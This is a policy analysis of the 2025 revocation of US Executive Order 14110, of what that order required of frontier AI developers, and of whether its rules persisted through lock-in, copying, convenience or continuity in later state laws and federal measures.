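# The US Retreat from Executive Order 14110 and Whether Frontier AI Rules Are Locked In

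## What Executive Order 14110 required, and what lock-in would mean

Executive Order 14110 was the central piece of US policy on advanced artificial intelligence from 30 October 2023, when President Joe Biden signed it, until 20 January 2025, when President Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. An executive order is an instruction to federal agencies that a president can issue or revoke without a vote in Congress. By the time Trump revoked this one, other governments and most of the leading developers had adopted similar rules or made similar promises for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Several of those rules and promises remained in force or expanded after January 2025, and the US government returned to the subject in June 2026.

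Many of these rules follow a common template. They cover models above some threshold, name a few severe risks and call for the developer to test for them. The developer may also have to publish a safety framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The remaining parts are reports to the government and government testing of models by agreement. Economists call something locked in when it persists because earlier adoption has made switching costly. Whether the template is locked in this way depends first on which of its parts the order supplied, because revoking the order could endanger only those.

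### What the order demanded of frontier developers

*Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the order's official text in the Federal Register, is 36 pages long. The provisions for frontier models are in sections 3 and 4. Most of the order concerns other matters, including civil rights, workers, privacy, competition and the government's own use of AI.

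Section 3(k) defines a "dual-use foundation model" as one that is trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (without human labels), has at least tens of billions of parameters, and works across a wide range of contexts. Its distinguishing feature is that it performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Examples include helping non-experts make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automatically finding and exploiting software flaws for powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model that could help with a weapon meets the definition even if safeguards make the chatbot built on it refuse.

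No official can apply that test to a model that does not exist yet, and Biden wanted companies to report while they were still training. The order therefore set numerical thresholds. Companies had to report any model whose training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a hundred trillion trillion), or more than 10^23 if the model learned mainly from biological sequence data. Owners of computing clusters had to report any cluster within one data centre that had a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster with exactly that capacity, running at full speed, would need about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations. Biden instructed the secretary of commerce to define the technical conditions for reporting and to keep updating them, and the order's thresholds applied only until the secretary had done so.

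The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from any company that was developing a dual-use foundation model or showed an intent to. The company had to describe its current and planned training activities and how it protected them against sophisticated attackers. It also had to disclose who owned and held the model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and how it protected them from theft. Finally, it had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, and what it had done in response.

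Until official guidance on testing existed, that last duty required a company to give the government only the results of "any" tests it had conducted on four subjects: biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. Once the guidance existed, the company would have to report how its model performed in tests based on that guidance. This wording comes closer to requiring companies to test, but doesn't plainly say they must.

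The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency inside Commerce, was responsible for the guidance. Within 270 days, it had to produce red-teaming guidelines, write generative AI companions to two of its existing documents (one on managing AI risk, one on secure software), and start work on benchmarks for auditing harmful capabilities, especially in cybersecurity and biosecurity. The Department of Energy had to build its own tools for evaluating nuclear, biological, chemical and similar threats. Commerce also had to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines.

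The reporting provisions did not create a licensing requirement, so they would not have stopped a developer from releasing a model the day after reporting an alarming test result. Developers had to send their reports to the government, but they did not have to tell the public anything, and the order never required them to publish a safety framework.

### How far Commerce got

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of Commerce that also runs export controls, sent a mandatory survey to likely developers on 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline. It did not propose a standing rule until that September, in the Federal Register (2024). Each quarter, a company would notify BIS of any training run above 10^26 operations, or any computing cluster above the reporting threshold, that it had under way or planned for the next six months. BIS would then send questions, which the company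 would have 30 days to answer confidentially. A company with nothing further to report would have to confirm that for seven more quarters before it could stop. The proposed rule excluded models trained mainly on biological data, which BIS left to a separate survey.

BIS relied largely on military need to justify using the Defense Production Act. It argued that contractors were building AI into aircraft, sensors and cyber defences, so the government had to know who was developing the strongest models, how reliable those models were and how well their owners secured them. BIS added that the government had to prepare for adversaries who might use such models to develop weapons.

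BIS's estimates in the same document make the duty look light. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that the 10^26 threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use". It expected the paperwork to take all new respondents together 5,000 hours a year. Spread over 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time.

Comments closed on 11 October 2024, and Commerce never finalized the rule. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, still listed it as a proposal, based on a copy from that November (*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, 2024). The order behind the rule was revoked two months later, so quarterly reporting never began. The revocation removed an instruction that Commerce had used for a survey and planned to use routinely, but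 the Defense Production Act remained law, available to any president who wanted to try again.

Two days after the signing, the Department of Commerce (2023) announced that it would establish a US AI Safety Institute (AISI) through NIST to support the department's duties under the order. AISI did much of the technical work, but the order's provisions on frontier models assign those duties to Commerce and NIST and do not mention an institute. *How the Biden-Harris Administration Created an Unlawful AI Regulatory Agency* (2024), published in National Review, nevertheless credits the order with creating AISI and objects that Congress neither authorised the institute nor appropriated money for it.

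The Center for AI Policy, which supported AISI, also complained in *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute* (2024) that the institute had received no formal authorisation from Congress. According to Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role in advancing AI*, the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte and others tried to establish and fund it through an appropriations bill in 2024, and he pledged in February 2025 to reintroduce legislation. AISI survived Trump's rescission of the order, as Fortune (2025) pointed out. But because a commerce secretary created the institute by announcement, a later secretary can rename or shrink it in the same way.

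### Where the parts of the template came from

Three months before the order, the Biden administration had secured voluntary promises from several leading developers. Under the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies would have every major new model red-teamed by people inside and outside the company, protect unreleased weights, work toward sharing information on risks with governments and each other, and publish reports on what their models could and could not do. The promises applied only to models more powerful than any then released. The document named GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the models for comparison but gave no figure for computing power.

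Testers were to give particular attention to biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyber capabilities, the use of tools and control of physical systems, self-replication, and societal risks such as bias. The order later required test results on four subjects, which match this list almost one for one except that they leave out societal risks. The order thus inherited developer testing and most of its list of severe risks, though deception to escape human control appears in its definition and not on the July list.

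Safety frameworks came from the companies. Anthropic released its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework before any government had asked for such a document in an international agreement, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Each framework names threats, commits the company to check whether a model is approaching a dangerous level of capability, and sets out security and other measures to take if one is. The threats named include biological weapons, cyberattacks, autonomous replication and AI that automates AI research, which is on neither the July list nor the order's.

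At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments secured a promise from sixteen companies to adopt this practice, which three companies already followed. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the signatories, which included Chinese and Emirati developers as well as American ones. Those that had not yet published a framework promised to do so before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The full text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), goes further than anything in the order. It commits companies to define thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they cannot bring below them. The signatories also reaffirmed the July 2023 promises nearly item by item, so American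 influence reached Seoul through the voluntary commitments. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) added further signatories in an update of 7 February 2025, after the order was revoked.

Government testing came last, through memoranda that AISI signed with Anthropic and OpenAI on 29 August 2024. These gave AISI access to the companies' major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. NIST presented the agreements as building on both the order and the voluntary commitments. The order had directed agencies to work on tools and test environments, but its reporting provisions did not require developers to submit models for government testing, and the companies signed voluntarily.

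| Part of the template | Origin | What the order contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for coverage | July 2023 commitments, by comparison with named models | A number, 10^26 operations |
| List of severe risks | July 2023 commitments; company policies added automated AI research | Evasion of human control |
| Tests by the developer | July 2023 commitments | Instructions to NIST to write testing guidance |
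| Published safety framework | Company policies, then the Seoul commitments | Nothing |
| Reports to government | July 2023 commitments, as a loose promise to share information | A compulsory duty |
| Government testing by agreement | AISI's memoranda of August 2024 | Public test tools, with no duty to submit a model |

The order mainly added a compute threshold and a reporting duty, and the duty had barely taken effect. Revoking the order could not remove companies' published safety frameworks, because the order had never required them. Revocation also did not end the promises companies made in July 2023, which they had said they intended to keep until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, and it pushed such regulations further off.

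This limits what we can infer from practices that outlast the order. A developer that still publishes its framework in 2026 might have done so even if Biden had never signed the order. The fate of the 10^26 figure and of compulsory reports is better evidence of whether the rules are locked in.

### Lock-in, path dependence and switching cost

Railway gauge, the distance between the rails, is a simple example of what economists mean by lock-in. Companies with connecting lines gain from sharing a gauge because trains can run from one network to the next. According to *Path Dependence*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of economic history, new railways have nearly always copied their neighbours' gauge, even when engineers preferred another, and established companies are reluctant to convert unless their neighbours do too. In the 1980s, the economist Paul David set out the conditions for lock-in: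 the parts of the system depend on one another technically, a common technique becomes more beneficial as more people use it, and the investment is hard to undo.

Path dependence is the idea that early choices shape which later choices are easy or likely. Political scientist Paul Pierson's *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000) criticizes scholars for using the phrase in two senses. The loose sense means little more than that history matters. In the strict sense, which Pierson took from Margaret Levi, the costs of reversing course are very high and rise with each further step. This report uses "lock-in" in the strict sense, to mean that an arrangement persists because earlier adoption has made switching costly, whether or not it is still the best choice. The switching cost is whatever a government or company loses or spends when it abandons one arrangement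 for another.

Pierson illustrates the process with an urn that holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball, puts it back, and adds another of the same colour. If the first draw is red, the chance of red on the next is two in three; after a second red it is three in four. After many draws the mix stabilises, but nobody could have predicted at the start what it would be, and the first few draws affect it far more than the later ones.

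The economist Brian Arthur identified four causes of this pattern in technology, and Pierson applies them to politics: large set-up costs, learning through use, the advantage of doing what others do, and expectations, since people back the option they think will win. Each has a plausible counterpart in frontier AI. Within a year of the order, the Department of Commerce had staffed AISI and gathered a consortium of about 280 members around it. Testers were learning how to measure dangerous capabilities. A developer could hope to show the same safety framework to several governments. As for expectations, leading AI companies wrote to Congress in October 2024 asking it to put AISI into law, which National Review took as a sign that the industry wanted to capture its regulator.

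David extended the argument from machines to institutions in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?* (1994). He argued that shared experience gives people mutually consistent expectations, so they can coordinate without a central director. He also compared an organisation's information channels and codes to durable capital equipment. On that view, a vocabulary of thresholds, frameworks and red-team results is an investment that is hard to replace.

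An example with invented numbers shows how a worse rule can stay in force. Suppose the current rule will yield benefits worth 100 over its remaining life, and a better-designed one would yield 130. Switching costs 50, because officials must redraft the rule, companies must redo their tests, and everyone must retrain staff. Switching would gain 30 but cost 50, so a sensible government keeps the old rule. The old rule stays as long as V(new) − V(old) < C, where V is the value of each rule and C is the switching cost. If the government had chosen before anyone adopted either rule, and both cost the same to set up, it would have picked the better one.

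By the reasoning in Liebowitz and Margolis's *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, staying put is efficient in this example because switching costs more than it gains, and the cost of change is as real as any other. The two economists distinguish three degrees of path dependence. In the first, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. In the second, people come to regret a choice that was reasonable given what they knew at the time. Only in the third does an inferior arrangement prevail even though a better one was known and achievable. Suppose changing the rule costs a state 50 if it moves alone but only 20 if all states move together. Each state would then gain 10 from a joint move, but it might still be that none goes first.

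Liebowitz and Margolis think such cases are rare because someone can usually profit from fixing them. They dispute even the most famous one, David's claim that typists are stuck with the QWERTY keyboard although a rival layout would repay the cost of retraining within ten days of starting. Lewin, in a largely appreciative review of their book, treats that keyboard as the theory's paradigm case.

Their objection also applies to the American episode. Suppose the old rule in the example has a value of 130 and its rival 100. The old rule now persists because it works better, even though nothing hinders a switch. An outsider who sees only that it has persisted cannot tell this situation from the original example.

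Pierson answers that markets correct mistakes better than politics does. Nobody can patent a better institution and raise money to sell it, as an inventor can with a product. Political bodies seldom face competitors that could take their customers, voters and officials struggle to learn which policy caused which result, politicians focus on the short term, and the procedures for changing law favour whatever is already there. This argument is persuasive for statutes but much less so for an executive order, which one person can revoke in a day. The order was probably the part of the template least protected by lock-in, and it had stood for under fifteen months, which gave the costs of exit little time to build up. The argument applies better to laws made elsewhere on the same pattern, though a law's survival because repeal needs a majority doesn't show that it would be expensive to replace.

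### What the lock-in hypothesis predicts

If the template had locked in by January 2025, other governments and the developers should have kept the same parts of it after its sponsor left. Coordination is useful because one set of tests and documents serves in many places, so adopters should resist even small departures from the common form, and latecomers should copy it even when they could design their own. Survival alone is weak evidence of lock-in, since anyone who thinks testing for biological and cyber risks is a good idea would also expect it to last.

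The poorly fitting parts of the order are a better test of lock-in, because their quality cannot explain why people keep them. The best candidate is the 10^26 threshold. The order set it as a stopgap, and it measures the size of a training run, although the order defined the danger by what a model can do. BIS found that the threshold covered almost nothing then in use. California and New York still put the same figure into their laws, but this may not be lock-in, since copying a number is easy and a high threshold spares small firms. A stronger sign would be legislators and regulators keeping the figure after it clearly misses models they want to cover, because companies and other governments have already built around it.

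The hypothesis also implies that leaving harms the government that leaves, and that this harm draws it back. The federal government might lose sight of what companies are training, or lose influence over standards that others keep writing. Both the harm and its role in any return need evidence. Harm to American companies or the public gives Washington no reason to return unless someone turns it into pressure on the government. And if officials came back because models had become more dangerous, they had a new reason to act, one they would have had even if every other government had dropped the template in 2025. BIS's figure for the reporting duty is 5,000 hours a year. A duty that light is easy to abandon but also easy to resume, so a return to it need not mean that staying away had become harmful.

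## Four readings of what followed the revocation

Between January 2025 and the summer of 2026, the federal government cancelled its rules for frontier AI, California and New York passed similar ones, and federal officials then began asking developers for early access to their models. Observers have explained this sequence in four ways. Some think the federal approach lasted because companies and legislators had already built so much on it. Others think that it was never locked in, that it lasted for reasons unrelated to its earlier adoption, or that the federal government never really gave it up.

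Most of these people were writing about something narrower than lock-in, such as one California law or the new name of a government office, so the arguments below are partly reconstructions that extend their points to the whole episode.

### The template held because too much rested on it

The case for lock-in begins with the companies' own safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, count eleven other companies that have since adopted similar ones. Companies soon assign staff and set up routines to carry out such a framework. Anthropic's, for example, has a Responsible Scaling Officer to oversee compliance, an anonymous channel for employees to report violations, and a yearly outside check on whether the company followed its main procedures. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026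 rewrite of the policy, has stressed how much effort the current safeguards took to develop and put into practice. Set-up costs of this kind are one of Arthur's four causes of lock-in.

Legislators then wrote company practice into law. Williams and Freund describe the frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a framework, with penalties of up to a million dollars per violation. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* calls the law a template that could shape federal and international rules, because most major AI companies operate in California and are unlikely to follow different safety practices elsewhere. When New York followed, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) described the two laws' "overwhelming convergence", which spared developers much of the extra work that opponents of state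 regulation had predicted. A third state that wrote its law differently would create that extra work and have to justify it.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, in which Laura Caroli and Aalok Mehta compare nine sets of frontier AI rules and proposals, finds that the compute threshold in Executive Order 14110 is still the reference point for most state bills and that European negotiators used it as a benchmark. It also comes closest to stating the lock-in thesis outright. It suggests that the final version of SB 53 may have had a "lock-in effect", since New York's act and a Massachusetts bill then moved quickly toward it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a paper on existential risk from AI, argues more generally that early technical and governance choices leave "foundational imprints" on later models. It gives the leading labs' safety frameworks as an example, but expects national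 rules to keep diverging.

The argument is that companies paid to set up their frameworks, states saved themselves work by codifying what companies already had, and each new adopter made it harder for the next to choose a different form. By the time Trump revoked the order, therefore, none of them needed a president's support to continue.

The claim about later adopters is the weakest. The effect that Caroli and Mehta describe dates from September 2025, eight months after the revocation, and consisted largely of other bills losing their more demanding clauses. A legislator might copy SB 53 simply because a governor had signed it and the big developers had stopped fighting it. Those reasons make copying it politically safe, but they don't make the alternatives expensive, and none of these authors estimates what an alternative would cost. The lock-in argument would be much weaker if a state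 or a large developer replaced a central part of the template at little cost. Illinois may test this, since its new law requires outside evaluation and the laws in California and New York do not.

### Nothing was locked in

The premise that the federal government could leave whenever it liked came from Trump's own staff. *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025), a White House fact sheet issued three days after the revocation, criticized "onerous and unnecessary government control" over AI development and announced that agencies would revise or rescind any actions taken under the order that were inconsistent with American leadership in AI. By then the proposed reporting rule and the duty to submit test results had stopped, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The only visible step required to leave was a signature, and Bob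 Gourley, a former chief technology officer of the Defense Intelligence Agency, wrote that the order was gone "just like that" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2025).

The other premise, that little of substance survived elsewhere, comes mostly from people who wanted stronger rules. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a brief from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), points out that California has no systematic way to verify what companies report and sets no minimum standard for their frameworks. The law does not require a developer that discovers a catastrophic risk in a model already in use to reduce it. According to ARI, a company could comply by declaring that "we do essentially nothing to assess or mitigate these risks", and it can drop an inconvenient promise by posting a new version of its policy.

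Voluntary promises have also changed. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Williams and Freund add that the company kept its existing safeguards, and that an escape clause had always made the promise conditional.

The sharpest example came in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and decided not to release it widely. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* stresses that no regulator could have demanded this restraint or stopped a wide release. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* observes that when the White House stepped in, it had no specific power to block deployment and no concrete thresholds for doing so. Wheeler (2026) similarly complains in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is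 not enough* that the accord Trump reached with AI companies that autumn lets them define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

So Gourley and ARI want opposite things but describe the country in much the same way. Each premise, though, supports less than it seems to. Quarterly reporting never began, so cancelling it did not show how hard it would be to cancel a working programme. A weak rule is also not necessarily easy to replace, and ARI itself warns that Congress could "lock in a standard" that cannot keep up with the technology. ARI also judges SB 53 against the law it would like to see, but the California law is in some ways more demanding than Biden's order, since it makes developers publish a framework.

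The best evidence against this reading would be harm to the federal government that officials attributed to the revocation. Saif Khan, who advised Biden's Commerce Department on technology, makes a claim of this kind in The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026), which summarises a Politico story. He argues that officials who dismissed the risks did "no preparatory work" and hired no experts, and so had to improvise when Mythos arrived. If he is right, the revocation did serious harm that only appeared later. But Khan is defending a policy he worked on, so his claim needs support from people with less at stake.

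### The template survived for other reasons

Rules can outlast their sponsor because people keep finding new reasons to want them. Two such reasons recur in accounts of this episode: the models became more dangerous, and the rules suited the companies they covered.

Rinehart (2026), in *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, tells the story about danger most directly. Will Rinehart writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. When he told someone in national security that he had worked on AI policy for nearly a decade, the person laughed and replied, "No one cared about AI until Mythos." Rinehart thinks the remark was fundamentally true. In his account, the administration firmly favoured innovation before April 2026. By mid-June it had ordered a classified process for testing models and imposed export controls on Anthropic's latest ones.

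Goldman (2026), in *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*, also traces the change to Mythos's ability to find software flaws. By early May, she reports, Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, was talking about a process that would prove models safe before release, "just like an FDA drug". Lawfare, a legal and security publication, gives the same explanation: some officials floated very restrictive licensing once they realised that unrestricted releases carried security risks. Dean Ball, who wrote the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, compares the experience to being hit by a wave. In *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate* he describes it as the moment when one sees that the state will of course have a major role in AI. These people had no attachment to Biden's order, and several had spent a year attacking policies like it.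 They changed course after seeing a new capability, so the change can be explained without the history of earlier adoption.

Mythos cannot explain the state laws, because the governors of California and New York signed them earlier, in September and December 2025. Danger from AI may still have contributed to the laws. ARI notes that in 2025 several companies reported that their models posed a greater biological risk, or found people using the models for cyberattacks. To explain the state laws, though, this reading relies more on convenience.

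CSIS finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while more modest ones that mirror what the industry already does became law. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. None of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contains that requirement. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a weaker RAISE Act than the legislature had passed. Andrews, who covered the signing for the IAPP, reports that the cuts followed pressure from the technology industry. Brookings also notes that much of SB 53 codifies practices that major companies already claim to follow.

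David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, makes a hostile version of the argument. *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, an essay against licensing AI models, quotes his charge that Anthropic is running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and is chiefly responsible for the wave of state regulation. Sacks means that a company obtained rules that serve it, whereas CSIS means that legislators could pass only what companies would tolerate. In both accounts, the rules lasted because the companies under them found them acceptable, not because switching costs were high.

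However, convenience is hard to distinguish from lock-in. A rule that mirrors existing practice is cheap for a company because the company has already paid to set up that practice, which amounts to a switching cost. Separating the two would require knowing how developers would respond to a rule that was equally light but built differently, such as a duty to carry insurance instead of a duty to publish a framework. If they would accept it just as readily, they wanted a light rule. If they would oppose it because their staff, tests and documents fit the old form, then their earlier adoption of that form partly explains their preference for it.

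The argument from danger is also incomplete, because it explains why officials acted but not why they chose the tools they did. Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *Trump's AI Oversight Plan Is Everything VCs Claimed To Hate* (2026), accuses the administration of tearing up arrangements, discovering that they were "structurally necessary", and rebuilding them in a worse form. This could mean that any government facing such models needs some kind of oversight, which favours danger as the cause, or that this government had come to depend on the particular arrangements it tore up, which is closer to lock-in. *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* presents the June export controls as something new, a sign that officials had begun to treat AI as a weapon. The more the federal tools of 2026 resemble those controls, the less the old template can have shaped them.

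This reading would be less plausible if neither danger nor convenience could explain why some parts of the order survived. The 10^26 threshold would be an example if legislators kept it despite its poor fit and developers gained nothing from it.

### There was little departure to test

Some people doubted from the start that the revocation would change much. Shaundra Watson of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, told the IAPP in January 2025 that the order's completed work, such as guidance and reports, would probably stay in place unless agencies made an effort to replace it. Cameron Kerry of Brookings thought Biden's order broadly resembled the AI orders from Trump's first term, which had also called for trustworthy and safe AI in government.

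Their expectation looked more plausible in June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). A few days earlier, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) had described a draft press release that gave the office largely the same responsibilities as before. The final name dropped "safety", but FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* called the office's primary role "more or less the same". CAISI would still evaluate models for risks, sign voluntary agreements with developers, write security guidance, help industry develop voluntary standards and serve as industry's main contact in government.

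The Action Plan followed in July. Trump presented it as a sharp contrast to Biden's policy, but Whitford (2025), who covered it for the regulatory news service MLex, found "a certain continuity", particularly on studying and testing advanced models. CSIS agrees that the plan's proposals for evaluating models uphold past US policy. By May 2026, Goldman reports, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. On this view, the episode cannot test lock-in, because the government changed how it presented its policy but kept the substance.

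Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics*, argue the opposite, that the change replaces one idea of the office's purpose with a competing one. The original institute rested on the premise that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science, so it worked on long-term risk and public accountability. The renamed one, they argue, puts innovation, speed and competitiveness first. Their main evidence is Lutnick's announcement that "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." They also note that OpenAI asked in March 2025 for the institute to become a "front door" through which companies could deal with the whole government. In their analysis of 10,068 public comments on the Action Plan, 41% of submissions from large technology companies favoured faster development with fewer limits, while nearly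 94% of those from civil society stressed the public interest, responsible AI and safety.

FedScoop quoted the same words from Lutnick but reached nearly the opposite conclusion because it gave more weight to the list of tasks. Carvão and colleagues wrote within weeks of the change, when there was little else to examine. The comments show how far the administration was from civil society groups, but not what CAISI's testers did differently. A list of tasks in a press release is equally weak evidence of the work done. Settling the dispute requires evidence on budgets, staff and the subjects of the evaluations. A drop in any of these during 2025 would count against the claim of continuity, as would signs that officials had to rebuild lost capacity in 2026.

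This reading is also limited because the work that continued was mainly government testing by agreement, while compulsory reporting stopped. The fact that the office carried on therefore doesn't show that little changed.

### Where the four readings part

Each reading may be right about a different part of the template. Copying might have preserved the compute threshold, and convenience might have preserved the published frameworks. Government testing continued because nobody ended it, and compulsory reporting lapsed without much resistance. The readings imply different answers to five factual questions.

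**How much did the federal government drop in 2025?** This question comes first because the other readings assume that the government departed from its earlier policy. If CAISI's work barely changed, its survival isn't evidence that leaving that policy was difficult, and the 2026 measures look like an expansion. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Goldman that the measures were a "180" for the administration, which is true only if officials had earlier changed what the government did as well as what they said.

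**Why did California and New York act?** The lock-in reading fits if legislators copied a common form because a different one would have burdened developers, but not if they acted on new evidence of danger or passed whatever the industry would accept. Hochul's explanation supports more than one account. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reports that she presented the RAISE Act both as building on California's framework to create a "unified benchmark" and as a response to a federal government that "lags behind". The wish for a common benchmark points to the value of coordination. The complaint about federal inaction suggests that the revocation, or at least the absence of a federal law, gave states a reason to act that they would not otherwise have had.

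**Did the European Union act independently?** If the EU had its own reasons for its rules and designed them itself, their persistence isn't evidence for or against lock-in to an American template. CSIS describes a "coevolution" in which many of the same companies, researchers and civil society groups took part in drafting on both sides of the Atlantic. It rejects both the idea that Europe exported its rules to the United States and the idea that the United States simply supplied Europe's. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for example, campaigned for SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU's Code of Practice, the voluntary code through which developers can show that they comply with the AI Act. Shared authorship can produce similar texts even when any government could choose a different one without disadvantage.

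**What did developers keep?** Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former Biden White House official, told the IAPP after the revocation that the country was "in the middle of a live experiment" on the industry's claim that it would govern itself voluntarily. He expected companies to be bolder about pausing safety measures, as would someone who thinks nothing was locked in. If convenience explains what companies kept, we would expect them to have kept the easy measures, such as publishing documents, and dropped those that might delay a release. If the measures were locked in, we would expect companies to have kept even the awkward ones once their staff and procedures depended on them or a law required them.

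**What measures did Washington adopt in 2026?** If officials were responding only to Mythos, they would have designed their tools around cyberattacks, whether or not those tools resembled Biden's. If they were continuing existing policy, they would have extended CAISI's agreements to more companies. The lock-in reading holds only if they returned to the older parts of the template because working without them had become difficult. If nothing was ever locked in, the next president should be able to cancel the new measures about as easily as Trump canceled Executive Order 14110.

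## How much the federal government dropped in 2025

Revoking an executive order cancels a president's instruction, but anything agencies have already done under it stays in place until somebody undoes it. The size of the federal retreat therefore depends on what officials did over the next six months with the rules, agreements and drafts produced under Biden's order.

### The revocation and the review that followed

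Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), Executive Order 14148. By a later White House count, he rescinded 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda that day. Executive Order 14110 is item (ggg) on the list, between an order on COVID-19 vaccination and another on sanctions in the West Bank. Trump justified the list as a whole by attacking diversity programmes, border policy and "climate extremism", and gave no reason related to AI. He left Biden's order on building AI infrastructure in force for another six months, until 23 July 2025, according to the notes in the U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*.

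Executive Order 14148 directed the heads of the Domestic Policy Council and the National Economic Council to review everything agencies had done under the 78 documents it revoked, and to rescind, replace or amend those actions "as appropriate". Revoking Biden's order left older measures in place. Biden's order had amended a 2015 order in which President Obama declared a national emergency over malicious cyber activity. In March, Trump informed Congress in a letter that this emergency was still in effect.

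Three days after the revocation, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), or Executive Order 14179, ordered a review specific to AI. Section 5 refers to Biden's Executive Order 14110 as already revoked, though the opening section's statement that the new order "revokes certain existing AI policies and directives" can suggest otherwise. Trump told his science adviser, his special adviser for AI and crypto, and his national security adviser to review all the policies, regulations and other actions that agencies had taken under the old order. They had to identify any that conflicted, or might conflict, with the new policy of sustaining American dominance in AI. Agency heads would then suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose to. If they couldn't do so immediately, they had to grant whatever exemptions the existing rules allowed.

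An agency had to act only if the reviewers flagged one of its programmes, which favoured programmes that nobody objected to. The reviewers' standard was also loose. The policy counted national security among the purposes of American dominance, so officials could easily argue that tests for AI-assisted bioweapons were consistent with it. If a programme survived the review, we can infer that nobody with influence wanted it gone, but not that it would have been hard to remove. Trump set no deadline for the review and did not require the advisers to publish their findings.

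President Trump singled out only two documents, both memoranda on the government's own use of AI. Executive Order 14179 does not name Commerce's proposed reporting rule, AISI, or AISI's agreements with developers. There was little need to name the proposed rule, because the instruction behind it had lapsed on 20 January.

### The rules for the government's own AI

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management, issued the two memoranda. They cover how agencies use and buy AI, so they fall outside the template for frontier developers. But writing them required OMB to go through a Biden policy clause by clause, and the public can see what its staff removed.

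OMB issued both replacements on 3 April 2025, ten days after Trump's deadline. The main one, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), replaced OMB's March 2024 *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Biden's version had separate categories for AI that affects safety and AI that affects rights. The new one merges them into "high-impact AI", meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights, safety or access to services.

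Before using such a system, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment, which someone outside the development team must review. Afterwards the agency must monitor the system, train its operators and, where appropriate, give those affected a chance to appeal. An agency that cannot meet these requirements must stop using the system unless its Chief AI Officer grants a waiver.

Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, found more continuity than change between the old and new texts. OMB kept the definition of AI, most of the minimum practices, the rule that agencies must stop using noncompliant systems, the Chief AI Officers and the public inventory of AI uses. It also cut the document from about 14,700 words to 9,700, and some of those cuts changed policy. Agencies no longer have to notify people harmed by AI-assisted decisions or let people opt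 out of such decisions. OMB also removed election infrastructure and many uses in education, such as detecting cheating and influencing admissions, from the list of uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact.

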